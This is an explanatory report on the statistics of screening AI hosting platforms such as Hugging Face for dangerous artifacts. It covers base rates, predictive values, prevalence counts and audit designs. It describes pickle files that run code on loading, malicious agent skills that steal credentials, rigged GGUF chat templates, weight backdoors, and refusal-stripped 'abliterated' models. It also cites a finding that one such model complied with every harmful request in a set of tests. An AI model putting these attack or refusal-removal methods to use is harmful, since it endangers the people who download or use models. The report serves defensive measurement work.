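# Base rates and the economics of automated screening for dangerous AI models

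## What screening is and why rarity defeats accurate tests

Screening means applying an inexpensive test to every member of a large population, most of whom have nothing wrong with them, to pick out the few who need a closer look. Medicine has screened for cancers and infections for decades. Websites that distribute AI models now do something similar, using automated scanners to check uploaded files for signs that they would harm their users. In both cases, when the thing sought is rare, even a test that is nearly always right raises mostly false alarms, because a small error rate across a huge harmless majority produces more flags than there are true cases.

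### Platforms, artifacts and scanners

A hosting platform is a site where people upload and download material for use in AI systems. Hugging Face is the best known; Civitai, which specialises in image generation, is another. In this report, an artifact is any file or repository that people share for such use. It may be a full model, which consists of the numerical weights produced by training and whatever is needed to load them. It may be an adapter (often called a LoRA), a small file of weight changes that specialises a larger base model. It may also be an agent skill, a package of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads to do a particular job. A few artifacts are dangerous. Some contain malicious code, some hide a backdoor (behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input), and some exist to produce illegal material such as sexual images of children.

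Hugging Face hosts too many models to inspect by hand. It holds more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and more than 18 million people use it, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), in which Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, Stan reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). As of December 4, 2026, the deal still needed regulatory clearance and was planned to close in the first half of 2027, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026).

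Hugging Face scans every file in its repositories for malware, and each commit (a saved change to a repository) triggers a new scan. If a scan marks a file as unsafe, visitors see a warning, and Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page advises the owner to remove the file. A file with no badge has not necessarily passed, because it may still be waiting to be scanned or its scan may have failed.

Much of the screening effort goes into pickle, the default format for weights in the widely used PyTorch library. To share a model, its maker has to serialise it, which means turning the data structures in a computer's memory into a file. A pickle file can also carry instructions that the computer executes on loading, so opening a stranger's model can mean running a stranger's program. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page describes a partial remedy, in which the platform lists each pickle file's imports,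 the outside functions that the file calls on. Keras, another machine-learning library, has the same weakness because one of its layer types can hold arbitrary code.

Outside companies supply further scanners. Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, catches exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for Guardian. Since October 2025, Hugging Face's file pages have also shown results from VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, with a link to the full public report (VirusTotal, 2025). The scanner from JFrog, another security company, is intended to reduce false positives. Code inside model weights "is not always malicious", according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for JFrog, and flagging every file that contains code would catch many harmless ones. The scanner therefore parses whatever code it finds and looks for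 malicious use.

All of these tools look mainly for harmful code. A backdoor in the weights or an adapter trained on illegal images may involve no such code, so finding either one requires other kinds of tests. The arithmetic below applies to those tests too.

### Screening a population and diagnosing a case

Screening means testing people without any particular reason to suspect that they are ill. A programme that invites every woman of fifty for a mammogram is screening, and nearly all the women it tests are well. Testing a woman because she has found a lump in her breast is diagnosis, since her chance of having cancer was already appreciable before the test.

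Platforms both diagnose and screen. If a user reports that a model opened a network connection while loading, and an engineer runs a scanner on that model, the engineer is diagnosing. Automatically scanning every commit is screening. A flag (a positive result that nobody has yet confirmed) is much more likely to be correct in the first case, even though the software and its output may be identical in both. Screening mistakes can also harm people who, unlike the patient with a lump, never asked for a test. The uploader of a harmless model may find a warning on its page.

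### The measures of accuracy

A screen needs a case definition, a written rule for which artifacts count as dangerous. That rule divides the population into two groups, and the test divides each of them in two, making four.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Flagged** | true positives | false positives |
| **Cleared** | false negatives | true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous artifacts that the test flags. Specificity is the share of harmless artifacts that the test clears, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate. Each is calculated from a single column of the table, so a developer can estimate both from a collection of artifacts known to be harmless or dangerous, without knowing how common dangerous artifacts are in the world.

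Someone looking at a flagged artifact needs to know how likely it is to be dangerous. Positive predictive value (PPV) measures this as the share of flagged artifacts that are dangerous. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared artifacts that are harmless. Both are calculated from counts of dangerous and harmless artifacts together, so they depend on prevalence (also called the base rate), the share of all artifacts that meet the case definition.

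One could measure PPV and NPV directly by establishing the truth about every artifact and counting, but this is seldom possible in practice. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out that in medicine it is often unfeasible or unethical to perform the definitive, more invasive test on everyone. Examining 3 million AI models by hand is also impractical. The usual method is to calculate PPV and NPV from sensitivity, specificity and an estimate of prevalence, using Bayes' theorem.

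### Bayes' theorem and one test at two base rates

Write P(D) for the probability that an artifact is dangerous, P(F) for the probability that the test flags it, and a vertical bar for "given that". Sensitivity is then P(F | D), and PPV is P(D | F). The two expressions look alike and can differ enormously. To get from one to the other, start with the probability that an artifact is both dangerous and flagged. There are two ways to write it:

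P(D) × P(F | D) = P(F) × P(D | F)

Dividing both sides by P(F) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(D | F) = P(D) × P(F | D) / P(F)

Flags come from two places, the dangerous artifacts and the harmless ones, so P(F) is the sum of both streams. With *p* for prevalence, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, this becomes:

PPV = (*p* × *Se*) / (*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*))

The same steps for cleared artifacts give:

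NPV = ((1 − *p*) × *Sp*) / ((1 − *p*) × *Sp* + *p* × (1 − *Se*))

Suppose a scanner has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 94%. Its developers might well have tested it on a collection in which one artifact in four was dangerous, since a test set needs plenty of bad examples. On a platform where nearly all uploaders are honest, suppose one artifact in 2,500 is dangerous. The formula gives a PPV of about 84% for the test collection and about 0.6% for the platform. Counting through a million artifacts in each setting shows why.

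| In 1,000,000 artifacts | One in four dangerous | One in 2,500 dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 250,000 | 400 |
| Dangerous and flagged | 237,500 | 380 |
| Dangerous and missed | 12,500 | 20 |
| Harmless | 750,000 | 999,600 |
| Harmless and flagged | 45,000 | 59,976 |
| Harmless and cleared | 705,000 | 939,624 |
| All flags | 282,500 | 60,356 |
| PPV | 84% | 0.6% |
| NPV | 98.3% | 99.998% |

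The scanner has the same error rates in both columns and catches 95% of dangerous artifacts in each. But on the platform it raises almost 60,000 false flags and only 380 true ones, so a reviewer would open about 159 flagged artifacts for each dangerous one. Across 3 million models, the same assumptions yield about 180,000 false flags and 1,140 true ones.

The NPV in the right-hand column is less impressive than it looks, because 99.96% of the artifacts were harmless before any test. For the same reason, overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless for judging a screen. A program that cleared every file without reading it would be right 99.96% of the time, compared with about 94% for the invented scanner.

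For half of the flags to be real at a base rate of one in 2,500, the scanner could raise no more than 380 false flags, equal to the number of true ones, across 999,600 harmless artifacts. That is a false positive rate of about 0.038%, or a specificity of about 99.96%, and it would require cutting false alarms by a factor of roughly 158. Catching all 400 dangerous artifacts at the current specificity would raise the PPV only from 0.63% to 0.66%. Checking whether a scanner meets the stricter standard is also hard, because one that just met it would raise, on average, fewer than one false flag in a test on a thousand harmless files.

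The other way to raise PPV is to test a population in which the target is more common. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* (2014) describes a blood test that predicted the onset of Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment with over 90% accuracy. The pharmacologist David Colquhoun calculated that a positive result from a 90% accurate test would be right 8% of the time in a population where 1% have the disease, and 32% of the time among people over 60, where 5% have it. A platform could similarly scan only the formats that can carry code, but it would learn nothing about the rest.

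### Likelihood ratios

There is a more compact way to do these sums, and it keeps what belongs to the test apart from what belongs to the population. It uses odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. One artifact in four is odds of 1 to 3, and one in 2,500 is odds of 1 to 2,499. Write Bayes' theorem once for "dangerous" and once for "harmless", divide the first by the second, and the awkward P(F) cancels:

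odds of danger after a flag = odds before × (*Se* / (1 − *Sp*))

The last factor, the positive likelihood ratio, is the rate at which the test flags dangerous artifacts divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. For the invented scanner it is 0.95 / 0.06, or about 15.8. A flag therefore raises odds of 1 to 3 to about 5.3 to 1 (the earlier 84%), and odds of 1 to 2,499 to about 1 to 158 (the earlier 0.6%).

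A flag carries the same evidence in both settings. In the rare population, it makes danger nearly sixteen times likelier than before, but the probability started so low that it is still small. Moving from odds of 1 to 2,499 to even odds requires a likelihood ratio of 2,499.

Multiplying the prior odds of danger by the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − *Se*) / *Sp*, gives the odds of danger for an artifact that the test clears. Here the ratio is 0.05 / 0.94, or about 0.053, which lowers the chance of danger from one in 2,500 to about one in 47,000.

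Likelihood ratios are convenient when several tests are run in sequence, because the odds after the first test become the starting odds for the second and the ratios multiply. The ratios can be multiplied only if the tests' errors are independent, both among dangerous artifacts and among harmless ones. If two scanners flag a file because of the same unusual but harmless import, the second flag adds very little evidence. A likelihood ratio also depends on the files being scanned. If the dangerous files on a platform are harder to detect than those in the test collection, sensitivity falls, which lowers the ratio.

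### How trained people misread a positive result

This mathematics isn't advanced, yet people who rely on it professionally get it wrong. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked a group of physicians about a disease with a prevalence of one in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. The physicians had to give the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease, knowing nothing about the person's symptoms or signs, as in screening. The answer is about 2%, but only 18% of the physicians gave it and 45% answered 95%, as Johnson and Tubau recount in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015). When researchers at Harvard Medical School repeated the question in 2014, 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and students were right, and the most common answer was again 95%, Science News reported.

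This question never stated a sensitivity, so it doesn't prove that doctors mistake sensitivity for PPV, though writers often cite it as proof. The 95% figure is the specificity, or one minus the false positive rate. David Eddy's mammogram problem is better evidence of the confusion. In that problem, 1% of the women have breast cancer, and the mammogram has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 9.6%. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* shows that the PPV is about 7.8%. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the PPV of screening mammography at 70–80%, close to the sensitivity, instead of 7.8%. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports that Hoffrage and Gigerenzer also found that clinicians often confused sensitivity with PPV, and were right in only about 10% of cases when the problem was given as conditional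 probabilities.

The wording of a base-rate problem greatly affects how many people solve it. In work that Johnson and Tubau review, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found success rates near 50% when they stated problems in whole numbers drawn from a single population, against 16% for the same problems in probabilities. Cosmides and Tooby reached 72% with a whole-number version of the Casscells question. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of whole numbers, because their version also told readers that the test catches every sick person, which the original had left out. Whole numbers help because counts such as "380 of 60,356 flags" already contain the base rate, so the reader only has to compare two numbers. A platform that wants its reviewers to understand a scanner would do better to show them such counts than a percentage for accuracy.

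Even someone who applies Bayes' theorem perfectly will believe a positive result too readily if they start from a base rate that is far too high. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* covers 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who estimated how likely various patients were to be ill before any test. Their median estimate for breast cancer was 10%, where the evidence indicated 0.2%, and for cervical cancer it was 5%, where the evidence indicated 0.01%. These estimates were 50 and 500 times too high.

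### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem well before model platforms existed. Intrusion detection systems read a computer network's activity logs and raise an alarm when something looks like an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000, expanded from a 1999 conference paper), Axelsson argued that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

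Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a million log records a day and one security officer who also has other duties. If there are two attempted intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, then 2 records in 100,000 are intrusive, a base rate twenty times lower than the one in 2,500 used above. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. A detector that catches both and gives a false alarm on one event in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day and two true ones. Its PPV, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate, is 66%. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, the PPV falls to 58%. If it still catches both but the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, there are a hundred false alarms a day and the PPV falls to about 2%.

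Axelsson argues that the hundred false alarms should be compared with the two intrusions expected, even though they are a small share of the 100,000 events. He also expected a low PPV to cause harm even if the officer had time to check every alarm, because repeated false alarms would lead the officer to ignore them all. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the arithmetic. Axelsson found no experiments on the question in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested to him that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

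He then compared his requirement, 70% detection with one false alarm per 100,000 events, with published test results. Systems that flagged anything unusual fell short by an order of magnitude or more. Some that matched activity against signatures of known attacks came close, but Axelsson doubted that they would do as well in the field, for two reasons that also apply to scanners for model files. First, in the largest evaluation, the attacks changed between training and testing, but he suspected that the harmless background traffic did not, which would mean the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless behaviour. Second, signatures cannot stay secret once a product is on sale, and attackers, unlike tumours in medical screening, will change their methods to avoid detection.

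The weak point in his calculation was the base rate. He guessed two intrusions a day, which he considered reasonable, and called for measurements to replace the guess. Not having a measured base rate matters just as much on a model platform. With the invented scanner, reviewers would open about 17 flagged artifacts for each dangerous one if the base rate were one in 250, and about 1,600 if it were one in 25,000.

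## Defining a dangerous model and counting how many there are

Axelsson had to guess his base rate, but several teams have now measured one for AI models. The highest of the four figures below is about 24,000 times the lowest, mostly because the definitions of a dangerous model differ. A prevalence figure is therefore of little use without its definition.

### Four counts on one platform

All four counts come from Hugging Face. The largest is in Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), which reports that the company had scanned 1.41 million repositories by April 1, 2025, and found "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports 91 malicious models in 705,991 repositories, found with a detector called MalHug. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports 41 among 105,000 models uploaded between March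 25 and May 5, 2026, found with a tool called ModelShield. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a post on the Malspark website, reports five from the latest scan, which covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026.

| Source | What counts as a case | Cases | Scanned | Cases per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
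| Protect AI | Ability to run arbitrary code, and other risks, whatever the intent | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories | about 3,670 |
| Ali and Case | Harmful action when the model runs, demonstrations included | 41 | 105,000 new uploads | 39 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Malicious code confirmed by reading it, demonstrations included | 91 | 705,991 repositories | 13 |
| Düzgün | A program hidden in a GGUF file, or a rigged chat template | 5 | 3,273,389 repositories | 0.15 |

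Protect AI treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because an attacker can disguise a harmful payload as innocent code. The rate of 3,670 per 100,000 is based on counting each of the 51,700 models as one repository. Dividing instead by the 4.47 million model versions the company reports scanning would give about 1,160.

Zhao and colleagues traced what suspicious code did and then had experienced researchers read it. Nearly a fifth of the repositories they studied were empty, and excluding those raises the rate from 13 to 16. Hugging Face labels getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, as unsafe. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of it in models, and none was malicious. A rule that flagged every use would have produced about forty times as many hits as there were malicious models.

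ModelShield runs each model and reports only the harmful behaviour it observes, so its results don't show why anyone uploaded the model. Düzgün looked at GGUF, a file format for running language models on one's own computer. The five files either hid a program after the model's weights, in a place that loading software never reads, or carried a rigged chat template, the small script that formats each conversation before the model processes it. The denominator includes every repository, whatever its format.

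Ali and Case list 41 models, 29 of which were still online in September 2026. Two months later, Düzgün reported five on the whole platform. Both counts can be right, because none of the 41 is a GGUF file and so the two lists do not overlap.

### Code that could do harm and code that does

A still broader definition would count every model that can run code when someone loads it. Most of the platform would then count as dangerous, since more than 55% of the models that Zhao and colleagues surveyed used pickle or a close relative. Many models also need custom code to work. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms and explain that a configuration file alone often can't describe a new architecture.

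*JFrog and Hugging Face Join Forces to Expose Malicious ML Models* (JFrog, 2025) examined every Hugging Face model that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them to be false positives. More than 28,000 other models were labeled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, and JFrog argues that people ignore a label this common. JFrog sells a scanner that competes on having fewer false positives, but the harmless getattr calls in the MalHug survey support its finding.

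Whether a flag is false depends on the case definition, though. If the rule is "can run arbitrary code", many of those flags may be correct. The narrower rule, which counts only files whose code does harm, seems better for a screen. Software can identify a file's format with near certainty, so a platform that wants to steer people away from pickle can label every pickle file without screening. It is harder for software to tell whether the code inside does harm.

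### Researchers' harmless demonstrations

Security researchers upload models to prove that an attack is possible, often by just opening the calculator on the machine that loads them. In early 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with "real, harmful payloads", but noted that most "malicious" payloads come from researchers or bounty hunters with seemingly legitimate purposes. JFrog's researchers then told Ars Technica by email that ten of the roughly 100 models were "truly malicious" (*Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, 2024).

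The ModelShield list has a similar make-up. At least 31 of the 41 models have "bypass" or "poc" (for proof of concept) in their names, nine come from a single account, and 35 had no downloads when the tool found them. Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware. Counting only those two lowers the rate from 39 per 100,000 to about 2.

Self-declared demonstrations can't all be dropped from the count, because people download them. The most downloaded model on the list, with 192 downloads, has "bypass-poc" in its name. One of the two real pieces of malware, a reverse shell (a program that gives someone else control of the victim's computer), had 108. The label also doesn't guarantee that the payload is harmless. An uploader called star23 posted ten models marked "for research use", with warnings against downloading them, and Zhao and colleagues found that the models opened connections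 to outside servers. Users reported another model from the same account as dangerous, and JFrog believed these users were victims of the model. JFrog thinks researchers should not publish working exploits at all.

JFrog has been inconsistent about the milder cases. In a 2024 caption, JFrog called a model that opens the macOS calculator an "unharmful" demonstration. A year later it attributed "clear malicious intent" to a model that opens the Windows calculator, because an attacker could easily swap in another command. JFrog's researchers had uploaded a test model from the account that hosts the second model.

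A workable rule classifies models by what their payloads do. The platform counts and labels models that open a calculator separately, as demonstrations. A model that connects a stranger's computer to an outside server is dangerous regardless of its description.

### Models stripped of refusals

Some language models contain no malicious code, but somebody has removed their tendency to refuse harmful requests. People disagree about whether a platform should carry these models. One removal method, abliteration, is based on a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused.

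*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. Heretic is a tool for removing refusals. On a platform of 3 million models, that is a little over 200 per 100,000, more than five times the ModelShield rate. The count relies on uploaders' descriptions of their own models, so it leaves out models without these tags.

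The first argument for removing abliterated models is that anyone can get them. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, argued at a conference that near-frontier capability was now open to anyone regardless of intent, and later told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from giving everyone finished models. There is also some evidence about capability. In September 2026 Anthropic found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that without its safety restrictions it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

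Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". People don't necessarily use abliterated models for harm. Arditi, whose research made the method possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, so a model's intended purpose determines whether it breaks this rule. In early October the platform removed a GLM-5.3 variant whose name ended in "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber". Another GLM-5.3 variant from the same uploader, with a name ending in just "abliterated", stayed up, though users must accept conditions to get its files. Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one and left others.

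A rule about advertised purpose is easy to evade by renaming the model. A rule about missing refusals would be harder to evade, but it would also remove models that people use harmlessly, and measuring scanner accuracy cannot settle whether that is worthwhile. Under either rule, the platform should count models without refusals separately from malicious code, which harms the person who downloads it. A model without refusals does what its user wants, so any harm falls on other people. Adding 6,500 of these models to a few dozen pieces of malware would give a prevalence that is accurate for neither group.

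### Counts of malicious agent skills

Several counts of malicious agent skills were published in 2026, and the rates are higher than the malware rates for models. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380 collected in January, or 160 per 100,000. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reports 131 confirmed in 134,934, or 97 per 100,000. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 in about 150,000, or roughly 270 per 100,000.

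Liu and colleagues gave an unusually explicit case definition. A skill counts if it shows at least one of six behaviours, such as stealing credentials or sending data out without permission, and if its code suggests intentional abuse rather than a bug. Two reviewers working independently had to agree. Even so, the count depends heavily on the details. Their scanner flagged 4,287 candidates, and they later re-examined a tenth of the 4,130 they had not confirmed. About 1.9% of that sample were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the total would rise by roughly 80. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired within the 60-second test. Some of those triggers may be harmless, but a definition that covered them all would raise the rate from 160 to more than 4,000 per 100,000.

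Etteib and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if it would harm the person installing it, that person's systems or the agent's intended operation. They reviewed 359 flagged skills and judged 131 malicious and 27 false alarms. They set aside 80 as offensive security tools, which attack other systems by design, and could not classify the remaining 121. The rate of malicious skills is 97 per 100,000 if neither of the last two groups is counted and 246 if both are. The team acknowledges that a stricter or more lenient reviewer would have reached different figures.

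The share of malicious skills in a marketplace can change quickly, as it appears to have done on ClawHub. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report of more than 800 malicious skills there, roughly 20% of the registry, which implies a total of about 4,000. Etteib and colleagues later collected 30,228 skills from ClawHub and confirmed 48 as malicious, or 0.16%. The registry had presumably grown and lost many of the planted skills in between, but the two counts may also use different definitions.

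Attackers upload in batches, which makes such swings likely. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced most of them to a few large campaigns. A single actor produced 54% of the cases that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *Technical Report* (2026), which lists 76 confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub, counts a skill again whenever someone republishes it under a new name or author. A case definition therefore has to state what counts as one case. Counting uploaders as well as uploads helps, because a hundred copies of one attack are much weaker evidence of next month's rate than a hundred separate attackers would be.

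### Random audits and their cost

These teams looked closely at the artifacts their scanners had flagged, but none examined a random sample by hand. The direct way to measure prevalence is to have people examine every artifact in a random sample and report the share that meets the case definition.

Estimating prevalence takes many reviews. To expect *k* cases at prevalence *p*, an auditor must review *n* = *k* / *p* artifacts. At 0.04%, close to the ModelShield rate, finding ten cases takes 10 / 0.0004 = 25,000 reviews, or more than 4,000 hours at ten minutes each. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, because the 95% confidence interval around a count of ten runs from about 5 to 18, which is consistent with any prevalence between 0.02% and 0.07%. The relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so estimating prevalence to within 10% of its true value would take about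 384 cases and 960,000 reviews. At the rate that Düzgün reports, even ten cases would take 6.5 million reviews, which is twice the number of repositories on the platform.

An audit that finds no dangerous models still puts an upper limit on their prevalence. If the true prevalence is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* random draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Ali and Case found no malicious models among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other hosting platforms. If their tool missed nothing and the models were typical, the rates there are probably below 10 and 30 per 100,000, respectively. A clean audit of 1,000 artifacts would show only that a platform's rate is probably below 300 per 100,000.

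### Sampling the risky part more heavily

Auditors can learn more from fewer reviews by sampling most heavily where danger is likeliest. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, sets out the theory. Every artifact must have a known, non-zero probability π of entering the sample. Each dangerous artifact that turns up then counts as 1/π artifacts, since it stands for similar ones that the auditor did not draw. For a platform with *N* artifacts:

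estimated prevalence = (1 / *N*) × (sum of 1/π over the dangerous artifacts found)

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Suppose 400 of a million artifacts are dangerous, and a rough filter puts 360 of those 400 into a risky group of 50,000. The auditor reviews 5,000 artifacts from the risky group and 5,000 from the remaining 950,000.

| | Risky group | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
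| Artifacts | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Dangerous | 360 | 40 |
| Reviewed | 5,000 (1 in 10) | 5,000 (1 in 190) |
| Expected finds | 36 | 0.2 |
| Each find counts as | 10 | 190 |

On average the weighted finds add up to 360 + 40 = 400, the true total. The unweighted share, about 36 in 10,000, would be nine times too high. The standard error is about 26% of the true figure, compared with 31% for a plain random audit of 25,000, which takes two and a half times the work. The main weakness is the right-hand column, where roughly four audits in five will turn up nothing, giving an estimated total near 360. Most of the others will turn up one case there, giving an estimate near 550.

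In simulations, Leipus found that targeted sampling can substantially reduce the variance of the estimate, but can also bias it when the filter's error rates or threshold are poorly suited to the true prevalence. No design performed best in every simulation.

### Why checking only the flags misleads

An auditor who dropped the right-hand column and reviewed only flagged artifacts would never find any of the 40 dangerous artifacts outside the risky group. The share of all artifacts that are flagged and confirmed dangerous equals prevalence multiplied by sensitivity, and the flagged group alone does not show what the sensitivity is. The filter would appear to catch every dangerous artifact, because the auditor would know only about the ones it had flagged. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

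The skill surveys may undercount malicious skills. Liu and colleagues' first scan did not flag 94,093 skills, which they classified as likely benign and did not test further. If one in 1,000 of those were malicious, their count would rise by 94, from 157 to 251, an increase of 60%. They describe the 157 as a lower bound. The count of 76 in *Technical Report* is less complete, because its researchers did not have time to review all their flags.

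Comparing two detectors gives a rough estimate of how many malicious skills both missed. Of the 131 malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed, 50 were found only by their own detector, 22 only by a simpler one that read each skill in full, and 59 by both. If the detectors miss skills independently of each other, both missed about 50 × 22 / 59 ≈ 19 more. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from the number of animals they trap twice. But both detectors used the same language model to judge what they read, so they probably tend to miss the same skills, and 19 is likely too low.

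### Correcting for an imperfect test

When a scanner has covered a whole platform and its error rates are known, one can also work backwards from the share that it flagged. That share, *a*, is the denominator of the PPV formula:

*a* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Collecting the terms in *p* and solving gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

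*p* = (*a* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

The hypothetical scanner from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 94%, flagged 60,356 of a million artifacts. The formula gives (0.060356 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.000356 / 0.89, or 0.04%. This matches the true rate only because the specificity was exact. If the developers had believed it was 94.1%, they would have got 0.15%, almost four times the true rate, and at 93.9% they would have got a negative number. Few developers can measure specificity that finely, so the correction is close to useless on raw flags when the target is rare.

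The formula works better once people have checked every flag and specificity is practically 100%. It then reduces to *p* = *a* / *Se*. Ali and Case also ran four other scanners on a subset of 10,000 models and inspected what those flagged, which turned up eight malicious models. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Taking five eighths as its sensitivity raises the estimated rate from 39 to about 62 per 100,000. Eight cases are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, and verification bias remains because a model that every scanner missed could not be among the eight.

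Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous artifacts and misjudges one harmless artifact in 1,000 as dangerous. In the random audit of 25,000, this reviewer would report nine real cases and about 25 false ones, so the estimated prevalence would be 0.14% when the true figure is 0.04%. A second, independent review of those 34 artifacts would take little work and should remove most of the error.

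### What is online and what is arriving

Prevalence describes everything on a platform at one moment. A scanner that runs on every commit mostly meets new material, in which the dangerous share can be quite different. Epidemiologists call the rate at which new cases appear incidence. If arrivals and removals are steady, the two are linked:

dangerous artifacts online = dangerous uploads per day × average days before removal

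Ali and Case sampled new uploads and found 41 cases in 42 days, or about one a day. If Hugging Face removed each one after 30 days, about 30 would be online at any time. Among 3 million models, that is 1 per 100,000, even though the rate among new uploads is 39 per 100,000. If Hugging Face never removed any, they would accumulate alongside the harmless models and the two rates would converge. The actual situation is somewhere in between, since 12 of the 41 were gone by September.

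The rate of dangerous uploads needs measuring repeatedly. ModelShield kept running until August 19, 2026, and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, or 47 per 100,000, a rise small enough to be due to chance. An uploader can also make a model dangerous after uploading it, as happened with two of the five that Düzgün found, so even a perfect count of dangerous uploads would miss some dangerous models.

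A PPV calculation should use the rate of dangerous models among the artifacts being scanned. The hypothetical scanner's PPV of 0.6% roughly holds for new uploads. In a rescan of a platform where the rate has fallen to 1 per 100,000, reviewers would open about 6,300 flagged artifacts to find one dangerous one.

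## Testing scanners that look for malicious code

The earlier examples used made-up error rates for the scanner. Several teams have measured real ones, mostly for scanners that look for malicious code in pickle files. Some tools raised no false alarms, others flagged every harmless file, and the same tool can do well in one test and badly in another. Interpreting a score requires knowing how the scanner works and which files the testers used.

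### How loading a model runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Python works through the list in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack. Most instructions are routine, such as putting a number on the stack. The risk comes from GLOBAL instructions, which import a function by name from the Python packages on the computer, and REDUCE instructions, which call that function with the arguments on the stack. Python does not check whether the function has anything to do with the model. Hugging Face gives the example of a file that holds a line of text for a friend. Someone adds a call to exec, which runs any string as Python code. Opening the file then prints a taunt, followed by the original text as usual.

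Pickle files can call functions when they are loaded. Even harmless models need this, because they contain layers and settings of types that Python doesn't know in advance, and the file has to name the functions that rebuild them. Almost any pickle file can therefore carry extra instructions. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, added harmless code to 8,058 files saved with PyTorch's standard function. In 95% of them, the code ran on loading and wrote "HACKED" to a text file. Most of the failures came from missing software libraries.

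The Safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only a model's weights. Pickle is still common among established models, though much less so among new ones. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found it in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

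### Reading the file and watching it run

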